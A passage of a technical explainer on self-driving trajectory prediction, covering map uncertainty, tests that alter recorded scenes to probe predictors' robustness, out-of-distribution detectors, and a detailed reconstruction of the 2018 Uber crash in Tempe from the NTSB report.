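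In the usual division of nuScenes, some places appear in both the training and the test recordings, so a mapper can score well partly by memorising them. One version of the *ReSMap* network scored 52.8 on streets kept out of training, and 25.7 when all the cameras failed and it had only the satellite picture.

### Why a confident map error becomes a confident wrong path

Most online mappers output lines without estimating how reliable they are, so the predictor treats a kerb in full view ten metres away the same as one guessed because a van hides it. *Uncertainty Matters* (Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which sensor noise makes the mapper draw a sharp turn where there is none. The predictor can correctly infer that a driver will follow the lane and still predict the wrong path with high confidence.

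A made-up example shows how much the confidence matters. Suppose an online map shows the lane ahead turning right, when it really goes straight on. The car in that lane is not slowing down, which 10% of drivers would do before a turn and 90% would do on a straight lane. If the predictor takes the map to be 99% reliable, the probability of a turn is

0.99 × 0.1 / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 92%

If the map comes with a reliability of 60%, because a van hid the kerb, the probability is

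0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 14%

The driver's behaviour and the drawn lane are the same in both cases. The self-driving car might pull out in the first case because it predicts that the other car will turn off, but it would wait in the second.

Gu and colleagues changed several mappers so that they output a width b for each coordinate of each point, along with the coordinate itself. Training minimises

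loss = log(2b) + |error| / b

summed over all the points. Like Motion Transformer's loss, this is lowest when the width matches the size of the error, so the mapper does best by giving wide margins where its errors are usually large. The predictor receives the widths as extra inputs and learns from recorded traffic how much weight to put on uncertain lines.

They tested four mappers with two predictors, HiVT and DenseTNT, on nuScenes, predicting three seconds ahead. With the mapper MapTR, the widths reduced HiVT's average error from 0.402 to 0.385 metres and its misses from 9.8% to 8.3%. DenseTNT also needed half as many passes through the training data. But with a newer mapper, MapTRv2, DenseTNT's average error rose from 1.21 to 1.26 metres. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) also found that earlier uncertainty methods generally made DenseTNT worse.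 Its own method adjusts how it uses the uncertainty according to each road user's movement, and it improved nearly every combination of mapper and predictor.

A more accurate map did not always lead to better predictions. MapTRv2 scored 55 for mapping and MapTR scored 45, yet HiVT's error was slightly higher with MapTRv2's maps. Adding the centre lines of lanes helped most, cutting DenseTNT's error from 1.21 to 0.85 metres, which was lower than its 0.88 metres with the correct centre lines. Gu and colleagues explain that the mapper sometimes drew several centre lines in one lane, which gave DenseTNT more possible endpoints.

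### Errors that move a whole kerb

Gu's method treats every point on a line as independent, although the errors along a real kerb are usually related. If a badly aligned camera shifts one point a metre to the left, it shifts the neighbouring points too. Suppose a kerb has 50 points, each with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors were independent, they would largely cancel out, and the kerb's average position would have a typical error of 1/√50, or 0.14 metres. If all 50 points shift together, that error is still 1 metre. A predictor that assumes independence can therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty about where the road ends.

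To describe these links fully, the mapper would need a table giving the relation between every pair of coordinates. Fifty points have 100 coordinates, so the table has 10,000 entries, and Gogoi and colleagues could not train a network to predict it reliably. They approximated it as

Σ = D + L·Lᵀ

where Σ is the full table, D holds the independent error of each coordinate, and L is a narrow table of 100 rows and 24 columns for errors that many points share, such as a sideways shift or a mistaken curve. This needs only 2,500 numbers. In early training they kept the shared part at zero, then introduced it gradually, since training was unstable otherwise.

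They gave the result to HiVT on nuScenes, again predicting three seconds ahead:

| Map given to HiVT | Average error | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Online map without uncertainty | 0.379 m | 8.5% |
| Online map, independent errors | 0.366 m | 7.6% |
| Online map, linked errors | 0.342 m | 5.6% |
| Correct lane map | 0.336 m | 5.4% |

The online map with linked errors came within a centimetre of the correct one. Part of the gain over the first row may come from longer training, because Gogoi and colleagues trained the versions with uncertainty for longer but apparently not the plain one. The comparison between the second and third rows is fairer. The test also used familiar streets and a short horizon, which both favour online maps. The result is good evidence that the links between errors matter, but weaker evidence that online maps can replace prior ones.

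Other recent methods also let a predictor rely less on a doubtful map. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives the predictor the uncertainty in each map element's position and type, and shows examples where predicted paths then stay inside the road. In *Integration of Uncertainty-Aware Map Estimation and BEV Features for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) shift weight from the map to sensor data where the map is uncertain. They report the largest improvements where people interact closely or the map is poor.

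### Predicting without drawing a map

A predictor can also use sensor data directly instead of lanes. *SIPTraj* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines lidar and camera data into an overhead grid of numbers that contains information about kerbs and markings without any explicit lines. Each road user's recent movement determines which parts of the grid the network uses. The network then refines the predicted path using the road user's speed, acceleration, heading and rate of turning, and training penalises paths with implausible acceleration or curvature.

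They compared this network with map-based predictors over six seconds. In the table, the average error is for the best of five paths and the final error is for the most confident one, in metres:

| Predictor | Lane map | nuScenes average | nuScenes final | Argoverse 2 average | Argoverse 2 final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion Transformer | Yes | 1.29 | 7.27 | 0.79 | 4.64 |
| Wayformer | Yes | 1.40 | 7.97 | 0.82 | 4.76 |
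| BEVTraj | No | 1.46 | 8.44 | 0.98 | 5.26 |
| SIPTraj | No | 1.14 | 6.62 | 0.74 | 4.84 |

SIPTraj had the lowest average error on both datasets. On *Argoverse 2*, though, both map-based predictors had a lower final error when only the most confident path counted, a measure closer to what a planner needs.

The map-based models had no camera or lidar input, so the comparison is between sensor data and a lane map. A network with both might do better. The training sets were also small, with about 32,000 examples from nuScenes and 35,000 from Argoverse 2, compared with about half a million in Waymo's dataset. Motion Transformer improved greatly with more data, so it could probably score higher than it did here.

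### Noticing that a street has changed

A prior map can become outdated when the road changes after the survey. Liao and colleagues describe a map of their San Diego campus that soon became useless for driving because construction had moved whole stretches of road. Waymo (2020) describes keeping its maps up to date by having cars upload data when they detect a change in the road. The update then goes out to the other cars, in some cases after the mapping team has checked it.

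*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced a public dataset for detecting where a street no longer matches its map, built from months of driving by a test fleet in six North American cities. Real changes were too rare to train on, so Lambert and Hays kept the sensor data and altered the map, for example by deleting a crossing. Networks trained on these artificial mismatches could also recognise real ones.

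Alarms are also hard to trust because real changes are rare. Suppose a fleet drives over 10,000 stretches of road in a day, and ten of them have changed since the survey. A detector that catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of unchanged stretches would produce 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones. If the system waits for a second car to raise the same alarm, and the two cars' mistakes are unrelated, about 8 real alarms and 1 false one remain. But the first cars to arrive get no warning from the fleet and must handle the new layout using their own sensors. Waiting also would not remove false alarms with a common cause, such as a shadow that falls across the road every afternoon.

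A car could instead combine the old map with its online map, but the network may simply copy the old one. *D2HDMap* (2026) reports that a mapper scored 80.7 when its input included a prior map with lane dividers, crossings and road boundaries, and did much worse without it. Those were the same elements it had to find, so the network had probably learned to repeat its input. *NavMapFusion* (2025) tested a mapper that used a navigation map with roads missing. Once more than 70% of the road lines were gone, the mapper did worse than with no navigation map, because it left out roads its sensors could detect. Randomly deleting 10% of the lines during training made the mapper more robust, with little loss when the map was complete.

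Roadworks are especially difficult because they can appear and disappear within days. NHTSA (2026) lists better recognition of freeway construction zones among the fixes in a Waymo recall.

### Driving with a prior map, or without one

A prior map shows lanes that the car's sensors miss, such as those behind a lorry or beyond the range of an online mapper, and people can check it before any car relies on it. The predictions in Liao's and Xu's tests were also more accurate with a prior map. But Voloshyn and colleagues point out that roadworks change lane layouts often enough to make remapping expensive. A car that needs a lane map can also only work where one exists.

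Map coverage has been less of an obstacle than critics expected, at least in large American cities. Waymo started driverless operations in Nashville in February 2026 and planned to add Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver that year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In October, Waymo (2026) invited the public to ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Small towns and country roads are harder to cover, because the cost of mapping each mile would be spread over fewer trips.

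Tesla and the London company Wayve build driving systems that work without a centimetre-accurate lane map. Tesla's system relies on cameras and ordinary navigation data, so customers can use it on streets that nobody has surveyed, but the driver is responsible for supervising it. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Wayve trains a single network to drive from sensor data and sells it to carmakers. Nissan plans to put it in cars from its 2027 financial year, and Wayve and Uber have announced driverless trials in London.

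Miles driven under supervision are weak evidence about driving without a map, because the human corrects some of the errors that a missing map would cause. Open-loop tests are a poor substitute. *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested a planner on a benchmark that scores planned paths out of 100:

| Planner's input | Score |
|---|---|
| Own movement only | 72.9 |
| Own movement and lane map | 86.6 |
| Own movement and stored memory of the place | 91.1 |
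| Own movement and cameras | 93.7 |

The lane map improved the result by nearly 14 points, which supports the decision of some companies to use one. But the planner with a stored memory of each place came within three points of the planner with cameras, although it had no information about the vehicles and pedestrians around it.

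## Tests that alter the recorded scene

A planner that scores almost as well from a stored memory of a place as from cameras gets part of its score for the wrong reason. Testing on unaltered recordings rarely reveals this, because a planner usually produces the same path whether or not it relies on the right information. Researchers can check by changing one thing in a recorded scene and running the predictor again. Deleting a parked car on a side street should not change the predicted path, but bending the road should bend it.

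### Deleting irrelevant road users

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, had people watch clips from Waymo's dataset and mark every road user that influenced the driver of the recording car. Five people labelled each clip. They were told to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as relevant if even one of them marked it. Even so, only 13% of road users did. These were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all road users.

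The team then deleted everyone else and compared the predictions of the recording car's own path before and after. For MultiPath++, one of three leading designs they tested, the average error for the best of six paths rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the error fell in 43% of the scenes, and the improvements hid much of the harm. They therefore measured the size of the change in each scene, in either direction:

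change = (1/n) Σᵢ |error after(i) − error before(i)|

If the error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in another, the average error stays the same, but the average absolute change is 0.2 metres. For MultiPath++, the average absolute change was 0.141 metres, or 38% of the original error. The lowest percentage for any model was 25%. The error changed by 0.1 metres or less in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and by up to 8 metres. In one scene, a model stopped predicting the right turn that the car actually made.

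The street is still realistic with some road users deleted. The labels are less certain, because in a queue of cars the labellers had to mark only the one directly ahead, although braking further up the queue would also affect the recording car. Some of the deleted road users may therefore have had a small influence on that car.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes. A network may learn coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. It may also infer where the road is from other vehicles instead of the map, since some predictions broke lane rules once those vehicles were removed. Joint prediction did not help, as one design changed by 34.5% when it predicted all road users jointly and by 26.6% when it predicted each one separately.

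For one version of MultiPath++, randomly deleting stationary road users from the training scenes reduced the change caused by altering the test scenes from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. It also reduced the model's error on unaltered scenes from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. More training data reduced both figures too. Across model designs, however, a lower error did not reliably mean a smaller relative change.

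### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, altered the map. They took *Argoverse* recordings, in which a predictor receives two seconds of the past and predicts three, and moved each point of the road sideways:

new y = y + f(x − 5)

Here x is the distance ahead of the car in metres, y is the distance to the side, and f is zero for negative inputs, so the road is unchanged for the first 5 metres ahead of the car. In one bend, f(d) = 0.002·d³ for the first 10 metres, after which the road continues straight at 31 degrees to its original direction. The lane has shifted sideways by 2 metres at 10 metres into the bend, and by 8 metres at 20 metres.

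A car could not take every such bend at its recorded speed. The highest possible speed is

v = √(μgR)

where μ is the friction coefficient (they used 0.7), g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the radius of the tightest part. That bend has a radius of 12.7 metres at its tightest, so the limit is 9.3 m/s, or 21 mph. If the recorded car was going faster, the team slowed down its past track.

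They searched up to 60 bends for each scene and kept the one that put most of the predicted path off the road. The table gives the share of scenes in which any part of the predicted path left the road:

| Predictor | Original road | Bent road |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| Rule that follows the lane centre | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a realism check using a simple rule that steers along the lane within a car's physical limits. The rule kept the car on the road, so the bends were drivable.

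LaneGCN did badly even though its input includes the links between lane segments. Bahari and colleagues think this is because past movement is nearly enough to predict the next three seconds in most training recordings, so the network learns to make little use of the map. In the altered scenes, the car has not yet reached the bend, so its past movement gives no information about it.

Training LaneGCN further on a mixture of original and bent roads reduced its failure rate on the bent roads from 66% to 46%, with no loss of accuracy on the original scenes.

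### Shifting a car's past track

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the past positions of one car and left the road unchanged. They moved each position by at most 1 metre, which keeps a 1.7-metre-wide car inside a 3.7-metre-wide lane if it starts in the middle. They also kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within the range of nearly all the recorded driving. Within these limits, they searched for the shifts that made the prediction worst.

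Small shifts in a car's recorded positions can matter because predictors extrapolate from them. A model might estimate a car's sideways speed from its last two positions, half a second apart. If a test shifts the latest position 0.2 metres to the left and the one before it 0.2 metres to the right, the estimated leftward speed rises by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 m/s. The position predicted for three seconds later is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 metres further left, which puts most of the car in the next lane.

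Across ten combinations of predictor and dataset, the average error rose by 167%. In 62% of cases, the predicted path moved by more than half a lane's width on average. On ApolloScape, a dataset from Beijing, shifts of at most 0.2 metres still raised the average error by 86%.

These figures are worst cases for a single moment. A car makes new predictions many times a second, and a track that distorts one prediction distorts the next one less. When the search had to keep the error high for three seconds on ApolloScape, the average error rose by 142%, compared with 239% for a single moment, and 22% of the predictions were wrong by more than half a lane, compared with 54%. A hostile driver would also have to follow the track very precisely. Zhang and colleagues regard the search as a way to find the worst realistic case, since a small share of normal tracks have similar changes in acceleration.

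In one simulated case, a car beside the self-driving car drove straight on, its position shifting by up to half a metre. The predictor forecast a lane change, and the planner's rules required braking at 12 m/s², well above the roughly 8 m/s² that good tyres allow.

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) later made the altered tracks more realistic by generating them with a model of how vehicles move. These tracks still raised the prediction error by more than 50%, and in simulation some of them made the self-driving car leave the road or hit another vehicle.

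Protection costs some accuracy in normal traffic:

| Remedy | Error on altered tracks | Error on normal tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts in training, plus smoothing of all tracks | 26% lower | 11% higher |
| Smoothing only the tracks that a detector flags | 12% lower | 6% higher |

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a better trade-off between performance on altered and normal tracks. The researchers trained a model on tracks that an optimiser had altered to make predictions as wrong as possible, along with realistic variations of normal tracks. Performance improved by 46% on altered tracks and fell by 3% on normal ones.

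A map also helps, if it is correct. One predictor's error on altered tracks was 31% lower with a map than without.

### Removing the tracking history

A car can lose a tracking history without anyone interfering, as Uber's test car did before the fatal crash in Tempe in 2018. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAP*, simulated the extreme case on *Argoverse 2*. The predictor still received each road user's current position and speed, but the links to all its past positions were gone. They tested QCNet, a leading predictor, and the newer DeMo, and compared both with their own system, HiMAP. The final errors are after six seconds:

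| Predictor | Final error, best of six | Final error, most confident | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet, with tracking | 1.29 m | 4.30 m | 16% |
| DeMo, with tracking | 1.17 m | 3.74 m | 13% |
| QCNet, no tracking | 3.23 m | 11.59 m | 52% |
| DeMo, no tracking | 3.16 m | 9.99 m | 47% |
| QCNet, no tracking, after further training | 1.49 m | 5.16 m | 21% |
| HiMAP, no tracking | 1.33 m | 4.61 m | 17% |

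The newer model was hardly more robust. DeMo's best-of-six error was 9% lower than QCNet's with tracking, but only 2% lower without it.

HiMAP reconstructs the missing history. For each past moment, it records which parts of the lane map were occupied, without identifying what occupied them. It then works backwards through these records from a road user's current position to estimate where that road user came from. When tracking resumes, QCNet needs 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of new history before its predictions are better than HiMAP's, and vehicles in the dataset travel 10.7 metres on average in that time.

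Trackers lose every road user's history at once less often than they lose one or two, so the table overstates the effect of a typical tracking failure on a whole scene. But the test is close to reality for a single pedestrian or car whose history is missing. HiMAP also depends on a correct lane map and on the detector finding the road user in the earlier scans.

A short history does less damage. Fan and colleagues gave a version of DeMo one second of history instead of the five it had trained on, and its best-of-six final error rose from 1.28 to 1.53 metres. A separate copy trained on one-second histories had an error of 1.32 metres. The missing four seconds therefore accounted for only 0.04 metres of the increase, and the other 0.21 arose because the network had never trained on short histories. Fan and colleagues' own system, TaPD, had an error of 1.20 metres with one second of history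 and 1.15 with five.

The QCNet results are similar. Further training without tracking removed about 90% of the increase in its error. In both cases, most of the failure came from an unfamiliar kind of input, which engineers can add to the training data once they have thought of it.

### Training in one place and testing in another

Moving a predictor to a new place also tests it on unfamiliar scenes, and every scene is real. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted three datasets to a common format and trained Motion Transformer on each. The table gives the Brier-minFDE over six seconds, for vehicles only:

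| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Each model trained on a single dataset did best on data from that dataset. The model trained on Waymo's recordings transferred best to other datasets. Waymo's data still transferred best even when Feng and colleagues trained a smaller predictor, AutoBot, on 30,000 examples from each dataset. They attribute this to the variety of Waymo's data, which has about twice the share of turns.

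Sensors and labelling methods also differ between datasets, which could explain part of the gap. To reduce that problem, they trained AutoBot on single cities within one dataset, nuPlan, using 10,000 examples from each:

| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

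People drive on the left in Singapore, which explains some of the trouble there. But the score in Pittsburgh also worsened from 2.4 to 4.1 when the training data came from Boston, though people drive on the right in both cities. Training on Pittsburgh data and testing in Boston did much less harm, so a company cannot assume that a model will transfer equally well in both directions between two cities.

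Training on all the datasets together was the most effective remedy. On nuScenes, it cut the score for right U-turns from 8.13 to 2.98. Feng and colleagues also sorted scenes by difficulty, measured by how badly a simple extrapolation of past movement failed. The combined data lowered the score from 4.52 to 2.97 on scenes of medium difficulty, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 on the hardest. More data of the same kinds may therefore do little for the rare cases that matter most for safety.

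Newer tests give mixed results. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a 2025 survey, still concludes that models trained on one dataset do not generalise well to others. *CAMNet* (2025) tested models trained on *Argoverse 2* on a dataset built from the messages that vehicles broadcast about their own movement. A simple baseline that assumes constant velocity was more accurate than all of the models until they were trained further on the new data.

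*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that APE, a method designed to transfer between datasets, did poorly on nuScenes after training on nuPlan. The standard predictors Motion Transformer and Wayformer did well on nuPlan after training on Waymo's data. In these tests, varied training data seems to have mattered more than a design meant for transfer. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) compares 24 datasets to test whether the similarity between two of them predicts how well a model will transfer. If it does, a company could use it to decide where it needs new recordings.

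### Whether the altered scenes occur

A search for failures will usually find some, and a road bent by a formula may not match any real road. LaneGCN's 66% failure rate comes from picking the worst of many bends for each scene, so it doesn't mean the predictor would fail on 66% of real bends.

Bahari and colleagues answered the first point by looking for real roads like their altered ones. They took 20,000 map squares, each 200 metres across, from each of four places (New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico), and used LaneGCN's map-reading layers to find the squares most similar to the bent roads. When they ran the predictor there, it forecast that cars would leave the road at some locations in all four places. This shows that such failures can happen on real streets, but not how often, because they chose locations that resembled known failures.

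The objection is strongest against the shifted tracks, which need a precise combination of small movements. It is weak against deleted parked cars or missing histories, and does not apply to the tests between cities. Altered scenes are most useful for finding out what a network relies on. Estimating how often a car will fail in traffic requires a representative sample of real driving.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

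If engineers cannot train a predictor for every situation, a car could at least slow down when it meets an unfamiliar one. The predictor's own probabilities are a poor warning, because they sum to 1 even when none of the predicted paths is right, and a network can assign a path as high a probability on an unfamiliar road as on a familiar one. Running several copies of a network and measuring how much they disagree gives a better signal but takes more time. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) reports 38.7 milliseconds for that approach and 5.1 for the method it proposes.

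Their method monitors the predictor's recent errors, which the car can measure once the road users have moved. It adds up the evidence in a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln[g(e)/f(e)])

Here e is the latest error, f(e) is how likely that error is in familiar traffic, and g(e) is how likely it is in unfamiliar traffic. An error that is twice as likely in unfamiliar traffic as in familiar traffic adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total. With an alarm threshold of 3, five such errors in a row raise the alarm, but one unusual error followed by normal ones does not.

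Errors are normally large in a crowded city centre and small on a motorway, so a threshold that suits the motorway would raise constant alarms in the city. Guo and Su therefore estimate whether the car is in a low-error or a high-error phase and use a different threshold for each.

The method also needs an estimate of g, although nobody knows in advance what errors an unfamiliar scene will produce. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) introduces a detector that does not need this estimate. It compares blocks of 50 errors with the pattern of errors in the training data and raises an alarm when the accumulated differences become large enough. It also looks at pairs of successive errors, so it can react when the predictor starts switching between good and bad phases more often than usual.

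They set each detector to catch 95% of the unfamiliar cases and measured how often it raised an alarm in familiar ones:

| Detector | Highway | Mixed city traffic | Dense city traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of each error on its own | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| 2025 method with two thresholds | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| 2026 method | 24% | 31% | 39% |

The newest method is clearly the best, but it is weakest in dense city traffic, where a robotaxi needs it most. Most of its alarms would be false, as with alarms about changed streets. If 1% of stretches of mixed city driving are unfamiliar, only about 3% of the alarms would be real, and a car that slowed down for every alarm would be a nuisance in traffic.

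The test scenes were also artificial. Guo and Su made them by shifting tracks with the method of Zhang and colleagues, which raised the average error by 148%. They argue that such shifts resemble the effects of snow, sensor faults or an emergency vehicle cutting in, but did not test the detector on recordings of those events. The two predictors they monitored, GRIP++ and FQA, are much older than DeMo.

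Any detector based on past errors also lags, because the car cannot fully score a three-second prediction until three seconds later. Such a detector can show that predictions have been poor since snow began or since the car entered a new district, but it cannot show in advance that the next prediction, about a driver just starting to turn across the car's path, will be wrong.

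## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's records and reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The records include the predictor's output at each stage, which companies rarely make public.

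The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 107 metres from the car. The software tracked her from then on, but it never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.

### Goals by class and place

Uber's predictor followed written rules. The software first classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then gave the object a goal based on its class and location. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software used the goal and the object's tracking history to generate several possible paths, which it updated as new positions came in.

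Three more rules mattered in Tempe. When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history and predicted from the new class alone. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block by extrapolating from their velocity, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

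Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The operators' training included motorised dummies that moved into the road. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians along about 150 metres of this road, although a concert nearby probably raised the number.

### From 5.6 to 0.2 seconds before impact

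The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, on a road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was walking from the central reservation on its left, across two turning lanes and the left through lane. The software recorded the following:

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | None |
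| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | No room to steer around her; suppresses braking |
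| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The repeated changes of class made a walking woman look stationary. Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions,

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

and after each change of class the predictor had only one. The lane widths in the report imply that Herzberg covered about 9.5 metres in 5.6 seconds, or 1.7 m/s, a brisk walk. By 2.6 seconds before impact she had therefore walked about 5 metres towards the car's lane since the first detection. The software then classed her as a bicycle for the first time, discarded her history and predicted that the bicycle would stay where it was.

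When a class lasted a little longer, the goal caused a different error. At 3.9 seconds, the software had classed her as a vehicle for 0.3 seconds, and she had moved about half a metre sideways in that time. A car can drift that far without leaving its lane, so the short history gave little evidence against the goal. The software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, at right angles to her walking direction.

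The constant-velocity model, which uses neither classes nor goals, would have done better. If the pedestrian walked at a steady 1.7 m/s, the model would have predicted 2.6 seconds before impact that she would be 4.4 metres further across the road when the car arrived, which is where the car hit her.

The software's plan to steer around Herzberg also relied on the prediction that she was stationary. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was at the left edge of the car's lane, which left free space on the right if she stayed still. But she was walking into that space. Three tenths of a second later, the software classified her as a bicycle again and predicted a path in the car's lane. By then the car had no room to steer past her.

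### How much room the car had

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². The braking formula, v² / (2a), gives the distance that the car needed to stop at that rate. At 2.6 seconds before impact its speed was 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s, and at 1.2 seconds it was 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s:

at 2.6 s: 19.9² / 14 = 28 metres needed, about 50 available

at 1.2 s: 19.3² / 14 = 27 metres needed, about 22 available

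A correct prediction at 2.6 seconds would have let the car stop with about 22 metres to spare. By the time the software recognised the danger, the car was about 5 metres too close to stop.

This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. Uber's software also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s² of extra deceleration per second, so reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds. The last column of the table includes that limit:

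| Time before impact | Distance available | Needed with instant braking | Needed with Uber's build-up limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 107 m | 28 m | 41 m |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | 29 m | 42 m |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | 28 m | 42 m |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | 27 m | 41 m |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | 27 m | 40 m |

Given the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. The software didn't class the situation as an emergency until a second later.

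The first two distances come from the NTSB. The others come from adding up the recorded speeds, with some interpolation. The table leaves out any delay between a prediction and braking, so the real margins were smaller. But the car did not have to stop completely to avoid Herzberg. She was still walking, and if the car had arrived a second or so later, it might have passed behind her.

### Suppressed braking

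The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than its limit allowed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators that it guarded against false alarms that could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Uber expected the operator to take over during that second, but the software didn't alert her when it began. The car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during that second.

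After the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within Uber's braking limits, so even without the delay, the software would only have sounded the alert and started slowing the car gradually one second earlier.

Even hard braking would have had a limited effect at that point. Braking that started 1.2 seconds before impact and built up at 5 m/s² per second would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. With the build-up limit that Uber later adopted, 20 m/s² per second, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The car could have done more. Tempe police found that it could decelerate at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate it needs about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, just under the 22 it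 had, but brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force.

### The Volvo system that Uber had switched off

The Volvo XC90 came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its own software took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

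Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. Without any reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the variations because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph.

Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, and both assumptions favour the system. Volvo also gave 43 mph as the limit for its pedestrian braking, and the car was moving slightly faster than that 1.4 seconds before impact. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting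 it.

Volvo's system was designed to act only when a collision was close, so it did not need to predict accurately several seconds ahead. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing its capabilities.

### The operator and the probable cause

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, just before the car first detected Herzberg, and kept looking down for about 5 seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

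She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet, but records showed no activity on it. Fox News reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while the show played. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

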